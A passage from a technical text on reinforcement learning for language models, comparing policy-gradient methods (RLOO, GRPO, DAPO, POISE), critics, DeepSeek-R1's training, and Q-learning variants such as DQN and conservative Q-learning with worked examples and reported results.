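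Because both methods give every token in a completion the same advantage, they can reward a poor choice. With many samples from the example's reference policy, the RLOO baseline approaches 0.35, so after A, token C gets +0.25 and token D gets +0.05. D's advantage is positive even though D is the worse choice. C still becomes more likely relative to D because its advantage is larger, but an exact critic would give a clearer signal, +0.1 for C and −0.1 for D.

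In GRPO's loss, the KL penalty charges each token β times

π_ref(a | s)/π(a | s) − log(π_ref(a | s)/π(a | s)) − 1

This quantity is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise, and its average over tokens sampled from the policy equals the KL divergence.

### RLOO against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, using Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion. GPT-4 judged the results against a reference text. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

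| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level gradient, learned baseline, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO on Llama is probably weak evidence about well-tuned PPO. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. The third and fourth rows are more informative. They differ by at most three points, so treating each token as a separate action, with a learned baseline, did not improve results in these tests. However, the completions were short, and the study did not include human evaluation or examine over-optimisation.

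*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. It reports that PPO with λ = 0.95, the usual default, did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with λ = 1 came close. This suggests that GRPO's main benefits are that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning, though the test covered only one model and one task.

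### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards from checkers

DeepSeek first used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 144,000 questions, with rewards from a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. For R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, DeepSeek replaced the reward model with programs that check answers.

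| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion, 37 billion active per token |
| Source of reward | learned reward model | programs |
| Completions per question | 64 | 16 |
| KL weight β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Longest completion allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |

R1-Zero started from a pre-trained model with no supervised fine-tuning. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for separating its reasoning from its final answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so a faulty argument that reached the right answer still earned 1. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

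Each update used 16 completions for each of 32 questions. The 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million completions in total, about 20 times as many as InstructGPT's PPO stage. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The answers also grew much longer, often to thousands of tokens.

When checkers score the outputs, GRPO needs neither a critic nor a reward model, only the policy and a reference model. Every 400 updates, the team replaced the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty limited how fast the policy changed but did not keep it close to its starting point.

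DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because its researchers had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. It still needed learned reward models to make R1, the released model, helpful and harmless in general conversation. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 updates and used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400, because training on them for longer led the policy to exploit them. A reward for keeping its reasoning in one language made R1 easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

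### Biases from the standard deviation and length

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Let p be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected update without the division follows ∇p, so training raises the average success rate. For a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the update with the division follows

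∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Training then maximises a different function, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. In a group of 16 answers, a question with one correct answer gets about twice the multiplier of a question with eight.

The extra weight also magnifies the checker's mistakes. Suppose all 16 answers are correct but the checker wrongly rejects one. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87, compared with −0.94 without the division. With a learned reward model, scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so differences that may be noise have as much influence as real ones. In its favour, the division removes the effect of the reward scale, as advantage whitening does in PPO.

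A second bias comes from length. *DeepSeekMath*'s objective averages over the tokens of each completion before it averages over the group. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in an answer of 1,000. The objective thus encourages longer wrong answers, which reduce the penalty per token, and shorter correct answers, which increase the reinforcement per token.

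The objective that DeepSeek published for R1 does not divide by length, so such division does not readily explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer. The researchers attribute the growth to the model learning to check and revise its work. They also suspect that PPO's usual KL penalty limits length, because every additional token can add to the total penalty.

Two variants from 2025 change these divisions. Dr. GRPO drops both of them. DAPO keeps the standard deviation but, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) sets out, adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by their total number:

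L = E[(1/Σ_i |y_i|) Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ_{i,t} Adv_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Adv_i)]

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in completion i, and ρ_{i,t} is PPO's probability ratio for token t of that completion. In the example with two wrong answers, every token now contributes −1/1,100. A long answer has more total influence than a short one, as in the original policy gradient, which sums over tokens. The separate clipping limits let developers give the probabilities of rare tokens more room to rise without letting probabilities fall faster.

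DAPO also discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. The rewards in such a group have a standard deviation of zero and give no information about which answer is better. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods through this standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO removes the groups where it is zero.

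### How training became partly off-policy

DeepSeekMath made one update after each round of sampling, so its probability ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. R1-Zero generated 8,192 completions at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, and made one update on each batch. The policy therefore changed 15 times between generating the completions and training on the last batch.

In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which used the same batches, the team set the clipping range ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in InstructGPT. This puts the lower limit, 1 − ε, at −9, which a ratio of two probabilities can never reach. Clipping therefore applies only to tokens with a positive advantage whose probability has risen more than elevenfold. The team reports that a smaller range cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while a larger one could make training unstable.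 Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping rarely applies, but they used shorter completions and a policy that stayed close to the one that generated them.

Asynchronous training generates text and updates the policy at the same time, so the policy may have changed by the time a completion is used for an update. Group baselines lengthen this delay because no completion can get an advantage until the slowest one in its group finishes. Larger groups are more likely to include a slow completion. If 5% of completions are extremely long, 19% of groups of four contain at least one, compared with 56% of groups of 16.

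PPO's probability ratios, also called importance weights, partly correct for changes in the policy since it wrote a batch. The usual weight for each token accounts for a change in how likely the policy is to choose that token, but not in how likely it is to reach that point in the text. Suppose the probability of starting with B has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Text starting with B is now twice as common in the batch as it should be, and the weight on a C that follows B doesn't correct for that. Weights for whole completions would, but they become very noisy in long texts.

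Venkatraman and colleagues trained asynchronously and ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much. They find that policy updates are sensitive to old data but that a critic is less so. They trained their critic on a store of recent completions, using each one up to twice, and its training remained stable when they allowed more reuse.

These experiments don't establish how old samples can be before training fails. R1 shows that samples up to 15 updates old can work at a very large scale, but DeepSeek did not report a test that varied only their age.

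### Critics with access to the answer

One reason to reconsider critics is that they can supply a baseline for a single completion, which avoids the delays that groups cause. Another is that they can assign credit to individual tokens, which matters more when a completion runs to thousands of tokens or a task takes many turns. But critics are often inaccurate. DeepSeek's researchers point out that predicting the final reward from a partial answer is especially hard when the model may later revise what it has written.

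Venkatraman and colleagues make the critic's predictions easier by giving it information that the policy can't see. In their Sudoku task, the policy fills in one cell at a time, and the critic sees the solved grid as well as the partly filled one. Without the solution, a critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be completed.

The extra information does not bias the gradient if it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to write. A reference solution meets this condition, and so do the other completions in the group and their rewards. Test results for the current completion fail it because they depend on that completion's tokens. Even when the condition is met, the gradient is guaranteed to be unbiased only if λ = 1 or the critic is exact.

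They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task, with two or three random seeds each:

- **Reasoning puzzles.** The critic saw the correct answer. It beat an ordinary critic with both one and eight completions per prompt, and with eight, both critics beat the group average.
- **Predicting a program's inputs or outputs.** The critic saw the other three completions in the group and their rewards. It beat the group average, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the average.
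- **Sudoku.** The critic with the solved grid did best, and the gain over an ordinary critic was the largest of all.

The runs with and without critics used the same number of completions but different amounts of hardware. The puzzle runs used four eight-GPU machines with critics and two without, and the Sudoku runs used six with critics and four without. The reported scores are rewards on the training tasks, so they don't show how well the gains carry over to other problems.

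A second method, TETHER, mixes the group baseline with an ordinary critic's estimate:

b = (1 − κ) × (average reward of the other completions) + κ V(s)

The weight κ starts at zero, and after each batch the software moves it towards the value that would best have predicted that batch's rewards. The new weight applies only to later batches, which keeps the baseline independent of the completions it is used to evaluate. TETHER did better than the critic alone on all four tasks in its tests. It beat the group average on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, roughly matched it on program prediction, and did worse on Sudoku.

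These results may understate what critics can do. On the reasoning puzzles, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training with both kinds of critic. At that setting, the first token of an 8,192-token answer receives about 40% of the final reward signal, compared with almost none at λ = 0.95. Comparisons that try only 0.95 and 1, such as DeepSeek's, don't test the useful values in between.

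### Reading values from the policy's internal states

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, a method that avoids the extra computation of a separate critic. A language model computes long lists of numbers, known as hidden states, for every token it processes. POISE fits a linear regression that predicts the expected reward for a prompt from these states and from the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. The policy has already computed these inputs, so the prediction adds very little computation.

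The policy generates two completions for each prompt, and the baseline for each comes from the hidden states of the other. If a completion's own hidden states set its baseline, good completions would tend to get higher baselines, which would cancel part of their reward. In a test on mathematics, using a completion's own states lowered the average score from 50.1% to 40.7%.

Needing only two completions per prompt leaves room for more prompts in each batch. Choi and colleagues show that if a batch has N completions, m of them for each prompt, and the quality of the baseline is held constant, the variance of the gradient is

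(Σ_within + m Σ_between) / N

Σ_within measures how much the gradient varies between completions for the same prompt, and Σ_between measures how much it varies between prompts. For a fixed N, the variance is lowest with one completion per prompt. GRPO can't use so few, because it computes its baseline from a group of completions for the same prompt.

The main experiments used 92,000 prompts from six areas, including mathematics, code and science, and the same compute budget for each of the three methods in the table. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

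| Method | Completions per prompt | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

RLOO with two completions per prompt did about as well as DAPO with eight, which supports the argument for more prompts. POISE leads by one to two points, but its inventors ran the experiment, and the published scores have no error ranges. DAPO also differs from the other two methods in more than its baseline, so comparing POISE with RLOO is the cleaner test of the predicted values.

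In the separate mathematics test, PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3%, only 0.8 points below POISE. The advantage of POISE over PPO is therefore mainly that its regression stays small, while a full-sized critic grows with the policy. Choi and colleagues also found that the hidden states of a 120-billion-parameter model contain enough information to predict rewards, although they did not train a policy of that size. POISE predicts one value per prompt, so every token in a completion still gets the same advantage.

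## DQN on text: adventure games and a test against PPO

PPO, RLOO and GRPO learn from text generated by the current policy or a recent version of it. Q-learning can use text from any source, because it estimates the value of the best continuation rather than the policy's usual one. Researchers used it to play text adventure games in 2015, but it has done poorly when the actions are individual tokens.

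### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, starts with arbitrary estimates of Q* and corrects them one step at a time. When token a follows text s, earns reward r and produces the text s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). If the episode is over, the target is r.

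In the two-token example, suppose all estimates start at 0, with γ = 1 and η = 1. The learner processes the completion BC from left to right. The update for B changes nothing, because the estimates for C and D after B are still 0. The update for C raises its estimate to 1.0. When the learner processes the same completion again, the estimate for B also rises to 1.0, which is its true value if the best token follows.

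With the policy gradient, B's probability first fell because the reference policy usually follows B with D. In Q-learning, BD completions set the estimate for D after B to 0, but this doesn't lower B's estimate, which uses the maximum over next tokens. The update also doesn't depend on which policy generated BC or when, so it needs no probability ratios.

### Replay buffers and target networks

A table with an entry for every possible text would be far too large, so DQN uses a neural network to estimate the values. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one on screen images from seven video games. The network outputs a value for each of the 4 to 18 available actions, so one pass gives all the values needed to find the maximum. It outperformed earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human on three.

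DQN training repeats these steps:

1. The learner takes the action with the highest estimate or, with a small probability, a random one.
2. The software stores the step (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent steps, a million in the Atari experiments.
3. It draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each: y = r + γ max_a′ Q⁻(s′, a′), or y = r if the episode ended there.
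4. The optimiser takes a gradient step that reduces (y − Q(s, a))², treating y as fixed.
5. At regular intervals, the software copies the network's parameters into Q⁻, the target network.

The 2013 version of DQN had no separate target network. DeepMind added one in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the resulting system, which copied the network every 10,000 steps and used the copy to compute the targets. This keeps the targets fixed between copies. Otherwise, every update to the network would also change the targets it is learning from.

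The replay buffer can make DQN more sample-efficient. The 2015 system drew 32 stored steps for every four new ones, so it used each step about eight times, whereas InstructGPT made one pass over each batch and then discarded it. Mnih and colleagues also argue that replay helps because consecutive steps of a game are very similar, and drawing steps at random breaks up these runs. They add that the buffer mixes behaviour from many versions of the policy, so a sudden change in the policy doesn't immediately change all the training data.

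Rare successes can be worth replaying more often than other steps. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that DQN did better on 41 of 49 Atari games when it favoured some stored steps than when it sampled them uniformly.

### Why the maximum overestimates

If two tokens are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, then each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two averages 0.55, because it is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth. The maximum is biased upward because taking it favours estimates that are too high.

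The bias usually grows with the number of actions. If m actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −e and +e, the maximum is too high by an average of

e (m − 1)/(m + 1)

This approaches e, the largest possible error, as m grows. If the errors are normally distributed, the bias has no ceiling, and it averages about 1.8 standard deviations for 18 actions and 4.2 for the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The bias is smaller for real text, because most tokens are clearly worse than the best one and errors for similar tokens are correlated.

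Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier tokens, and each step can add more. If every maximum added 0.05, the estimated value of the first token in a 40-token completion would be too high by almost 2, even if no completion could score more than 1.

Overestimation does harm only when it is uneven, because adding the same amount to every estimate would not change which action ranks highest. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found overestimates in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose.

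Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the action and the other to value it:

y = r + γ Q⁻(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′, a′))

If the two networks' errors were independent, the second would give a fair value to an action that the first overrated. But the second, the target network, is an older copy of the first, so they share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. With the correction, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

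### An overrated token, online and offline

In the two-token example, overrating the worthless token E at 1.5 also raises A's estimate to 1.5, above B's 1.0. The table shows how an online learner recovers. It assumes that the other estimates are correct and that each update moves an estimate all the way to its target.

| | Before writing anything | After writing AE | After writing AC |
|---|---|---|---|
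| Estimate for E after A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate for A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Estimate for B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Completion the learner would write next | AE | AC | BC |

The learner writes a worthless completion and a mediocre one before it settles on the best. A real network would need more attempts because each update moves its value estimates only part of the way to their targets. It would also have far more tokens whose values it could get wrong.

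Double DQN may not help with E. The dataset has no example of E after A, so training has not corrected either network's estimate.

An offline learner can't try AE. About half of the reference model's completions start with A, and each one trains A's estimate towards 1.5, so more data from the same source would only reinforce the error. The resulting policy would write AE and earn 0, less than the reference model's average of 0.35. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes the general problem, in which a learner can visit a state often without correcting its value because the target depends on another state that it never visits.

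No completion in the example scores more than 1.0, so the developer could cap every target at 1.0. This would make the error smaller, but A would then tie with B at 1.0, and the estimates still wouldn't show which token is better. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimates for tokens that the data don't contain.

### How value estimates can diverge

Estimates can also grow without limit, even when the target contains no maximum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. The example has two states, the first of which leads to the second, and every reward is 0. The value function has a single parameter, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w, so the correct value of w is 0.

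Now train only on the first state. Its estimate is w and its target is γ × 2w, so each update changes w in proportion to

2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

With γ = 1, any positive w grows at every update. Each increase in the estimate raises its target by twice as much, so the gap between them widens. At a learning rate of 0.1, w would be nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 updates. If the learner also trained on the second state as often as the policy visits it, those updates would bring w back to 0.

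This failure comes from a combination that Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad: function approximation (here, one parameter shared between two states), bootstrapping and off-policy data. DQN has all three, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. PPO's critic also uses function approximation and often bootstraps, but its data come from a recent version of the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that on-policy data guarantee convergence to a good approximation for simple linear value functions.

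Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested how often DQN diverges in practice. They trained 336 variants three times each on 57 Atari games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Without a target network, value estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs. Choosing actions with a separate network, but valuing them with the network being trained, reduced this to 33%. Variants that used a target network to value actions were the most stable.

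Many estimates rose above a million and then returned to plausible levels, and none grew without bound. Estimates passed the limit more often in larger networks, contrary to what the researchers had expected, and also when replay sampled certain steps much more often than others. These networks were far smaller than language models, so the effect of size may not hold there.

Adding up the actual rewards from several steps before bootstrapping made the runs more stable. For text, using the final score as the target for every token would remove bootstrapping entirely, but the estimates would then describe how well the stored completions turned out instead of how well the best continuation would. In the example, B's estimate would go back to 0.2.

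### Text adventures with simple commands

In a text adventure, the game describes a scene and the player types a command such as "go east". In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015) trained a DQN to play two of these games. A recurrent network called an LSTM reads the description word by word, and the average of its outputs represents the state. A second network scores every verb and every object, and a command's value is the average of its verb and object scores.

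The larger game has 6 verbs and 37 objects, which combine into 222 commands but need only 43 outputs. But this simplification forces the ranking of the objects in any given scene to be the same for every verb.

The smaller game is set in a house with four rooms, and its instructions are deliberately confusing. "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now" means the player should go to the kitchen and eat the apple. The larger game's main task is to cross a broken bridge, which takes at least five steps and carries a risk of falling. The table compares the LSTM with networks whose input records only which words, or which pairs of neighbouring words, occur in the description.

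| Input to the network | House: tasks completed | Bridge: tasks completed | Bridge: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random commands) | 10% | 5% | – |
| Individual words | 46% | 82% | −12.68 |
| Word pairs | 48% | 97% | −26.68 |
| LSTM | 100% | 96% | −11.33 |

The networks without an LSTM couldn't reliably distinguish "not sleepy but hungry" from "not hungry but sleepy". On the bridge, the network that used word pairs completed as many tasks as the LSTM but collected more penalties. All these agents learned by DQN, so the comparison shows that reading the text well matters but doesn't test DQN against another learning method.

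In the house, the LSTM agent reached 100% after about 50 rounds of training with 50 episodes each. It reached that level about 50 rounds sooner when a quarter of every batch came from steps that had earned a reward than it did with uniform replay. Reusing the trained LSTM in a house with a different layout saved almost 20 rounds, an early sign of how much starting with a network already trained on text can help.

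The larger game also has a secret tomb, but Narasimhan and colleagues left it out because finding it requires memory and planning. *TextWorld* (2018), which introduced a later set of text games, points out that this agent sees only the current description, with no record of earlier scenes or commands.

### Choosing among candidate sentences

Other games offer the player a choice of sentences, which can change at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN) for these games. One network turns the scene into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a candidate sentence. The DRRN estimates the value of choosing that sentence by taking the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It scores each candidate separately,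 so the number of choices can vary.

They tested it on *Saving John*, which offers at most four choices at a time, and *Machine of Death*, which offers at most nine. They compared it with two DQNs. One reads the scene together with all the choices and has an output for each position in the list. The other reads the scene with one choice at a time. The table gives average final rewards for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

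| Player | *Saving John* | *Machine of Death* |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | about −7 | about −8 |
| DQN, one choice at a time | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| DQN, all choices together | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| DRRN | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| People, first attempts | – | −5.5 |
| People, with experience | – | 16.0 |

The best ending of *Saving John* is worth 20, so the DRRN played it almost perfectly after about 4,000 episodes of training. When two people reworded nearly all the choices in *Machine of Death*, the trained DRRN still averaged 10.5. The two DQNs also kept their lower scores, so handling new wording didn't depend on the DRRN's design.

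He et al. also computed the network's values for sentences that the game never offers. In one scene, people are fleeing in terror, and the two real choices, looking up and ignoring the alarm, have values of 16.6 and −21.5. The network assigns a value to any sentence, sensible or not, and gives "Insert a coin" −1.4. Errors in the values of absent choices are harmless in the game because the player can only pick from the list, but they could matter for a model that writes its own text without such a list.

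### From a few choices to a whole vocabulary

DQN becomes much harder to train when each action is a token from a language model's vocabulary. Each stored step directly corrects the value estimate for only one token, the one that appears in the text, but the target uses the maximum over all 50,257 tokens. The other estimates change only as a side effect of training the shared network, so many can be wrong at once, and the target uses the highest one even if it is wrong. Computing the maximum takes little compute, since a language model already outputs a number for every token.

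The final reward also takes a long time to reach the early tokens. As in the BC example, a one-step update moves it back by a single token. If a buffer held one 40-token completion and the learner kept a separate estimate for each token, carrying the score from the last token to the first would take about 1,600 random draws on average. A target network adds another delay because it has to copy each new value before the preceding token's estimate can be updated from it. A network that generalises well across positions could be faster. The policy gradient avoids this delay by using the final score to update the probabilities of all 40 tokens at once.

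The early game agents avoided most of this problem because their tasks were short and they discounted future rewards heavily. Narasimhan and colleagues set γ to 0.5, and He and colleagues set it to 0.9. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, so discounting doesn't shrink errors as they propagate back to earlier steps.

Finally, DQN has no natural starting values. PPO starts from a fine-tuned model that already writes well, but a new output layer for estimating action values starts with random weights, so its highest-valued token is arbitrary. The model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, could serve as starting values, but they aren't estimates of reward. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 10 to every action value raises the predicted reward by 10. Later methods use losses designed to deal with this mismatch.

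### A small pilot with GPT-2

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a Stanford student project by Qian, Xu and Dupenloup, ran into all three difficulties. The students trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews as positively as possible. The model could add up to 40 tokens, and a sentiment classifier gave a score at the end. They added a randomly initialised network on top of GPT-2 to estimate the value of each token. After about 30,000 training steps, the model had learned little, and its text often consisted of repeated or random tokens.

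The test was too short to show much about DQN. The learner took one gradient step for each new token, so it generated only about 750 completions. The PPO runs in the same project generated 1,280 tokens per gradient step, so they would have produced that much text in about 24 steps. The students had no time to tune DQN and considered a working implementation a success.

Their exploration method also suits games better than text, because a random command is often reasonable to try in a game, while a random token usually spoils a sentence. The learner chose a random token with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 10,000 steps, so about half of the first 10,000 tokens were random, and they stayed in the buffer for the rest of the run. Even at 0.05, 87% of 40-token completions would contain at least one random token.

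### Google's test of DQN against PPO

A team mostly at Google ran a much larger test. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared methods for learning from human feedback in over 3,500 training runs, using more than 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The number of methods is seventeen in the abstract, sixteen in the introduction and eighteen in the results table.

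Every run started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers in dialogue. A reward model of the same size scored the completions. For summaries, the team also tried a rule-based reward that favoured word overlap with a reference summary and penalised length.

Each method had the same computing budget and three settings to tune, with three values for each. The settings were the learning rate, the KL weight β, and one specific to the method. For DQN, this was how often to update the target network. For PPO, it was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. The team picked the best runs by reward and word overlap, then compared their output with that of the fine-tuned model from which training started. The table shows how often two Gemma judges, with 2 billion and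 7 billion parameters, preferred the trained model.

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Inverse Q-learning | 49% | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| Policy iteration | 45% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Path consistency learning | 41% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
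| DQN | 32% | 36% | 35% | 42% |

DQN came last of the eighteen in every column. Its scores are all below 50%, so training made the model worse. PPO came tenth on summaries and sixth on dialogue, where the 7-billion-parameter judge gave it the same score as two other methods. Inverse Q-learning, policy iteration and path consistency learning also rely on value estimates in some form, and all three did worse than PPO, so the problem may not be limited to DQN. The high scores for REINFORCE and GRPO support Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that simpler policy gradient methods can beat PPO.

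The comparison used 200 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about seven points. PPO's 54% on summaries could therefore be due to chance, but its lead of 17 to 23 points over DQN is too large for that. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were purely random, they would pull every score towards 50%, and the true gap would be wider. Scores of 58% and 35% would then correspond to true win rates of about 70% and 12%. But the mistakes are probably not purely random, because a judge that made random mistakes at that rate could not give any method more than 70% on average, and GRPO got 75%. If the judge systematically favours some feature, such as length, the ranking could reflect that as well as quality.

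Some runs reached high rewards through mode collapse, in which the model produces the same output over and over. One published example is a summary that repeats the fragment "increa" dozens of times. Spangher and colleagues therefore recommend reading reward curves alongside win rates. DPO normally learns from a fixed set of preferences, but these experiments collected new ones during training, so the DPO results don't show how well it works offline.

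DQN might do better with other settings. Its best runs all used β = 0.3, the strongest KL penalty in the search, whereas PPO's best runs used 0.05 or 0.1. An even stronger penalty might have helped DQN, but perhaps only by keeping the model closer to its starting point. A model that never changed would score about 50%. The team lists 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the best learning rate for DQN on summaries, but that value isn't among those it says it searched, so it is unclear exactly how much tuning was done.

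It's unclear from the published details why DQN failed, because they leave out how the team initialised the action values, how the learner explored and how much it reused stored text. The team also gave the methods the same amount of computation, not the same number of completions, so the test doesn't show whether replay lets DQN learn from less text. Learning from less text would matter most when each new score is expensive, for example when a person provides it.

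## Conservative Q-learning: learning negotiation from recorded dialogues

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the DQN loss that lowers the value estimates of actions the dataset doesn't contain. Researchers at Berkeley and Google published it in 2020 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later, a Berkeley group used it with recorded negotiations between people to train a chatbot that sells second-hand goods.

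### Errors that a fixed dataset can't correct

In the two-token example, an offline learner that overrates E after A cannot correct the error, because no recorded completion contains AE. Such gaps are normal in language data, because most partial texts longer than a few words occur only once in a dataset, followed by a single token. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the errors can persist on simulated robot tasks even with a million recorded steps.

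Unfamiliar texts cause less trouble during training than unfamiliar tokens. Every target depends on a text in the dataset, so the learner needs estimates for unseen next tokens but never for unseen texts. Once in use, however, the policy can generate a text unlike any in the data.

CQL changes the wrong estimates directly. Most earlier offline methods left them in place and instead kept the policy close to the behaviour policy, so that the targets would use only familiar actions. Kumar and colleagues tested one such method, BEAR, on recordings of an expert policy controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The best of several random actions had a higher estimate than the expert's action, the gap grew during training, and the robot's performance eventually deteriorated.

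### The conservative penalty

For each recorded step, in which token a follows text s, the CQL loss is

loss = α [log Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ [Q(s, a) − y]²

The first term is the penalty, weighted by α. Its log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, equal to 2.05 for values of 0.6, 0.4 and 1.5. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes down the highest estimates, whichever tokens they belong to, and pushes up the estimate for the token in the data. The second term, the squared Bellman error, is the square of the gap between the estimate and the usual Q-learning target, y = r + max_a′ Q⁻(s′, a′).

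Averaged over the recorded steps that start from the same text, the gradient of the penalty with respect to Q(s, a) is α times

exp Q(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − (frequency of a after s in the data)

The first part is the token's probability under a softmax that takes the action values as logits. An estimate falls if this probability exceeds the token's frequency in the data and rises if it is lower. The table shows two gradient steps of size 1 on the penalty alone, for the tokens that can follow A.

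| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Frequency in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Estimate at the start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Softmax probability at the start | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Estimate after one step | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Estimate after two steps | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

E drops from first place to last even though AE never appears in the recorded dialogues, but C and D are now overvalued. In the full loss, the Bellman term pulls them back towards 0.6 and 0.4. It doesn't affect E, because E has no recorded step. If every token had its own estimate, E's would keep falling throughout training, but more and more slowly.

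### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, CQL doesn't overestimate how well its policy will do. The proof is easiest to follow when the penalty lowers values in proportion to the policy's own probabilities and each token has a separate estimate. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero then gives

Q(s, a) = y − α [π(a | s) / π_data(a | s) − 1]

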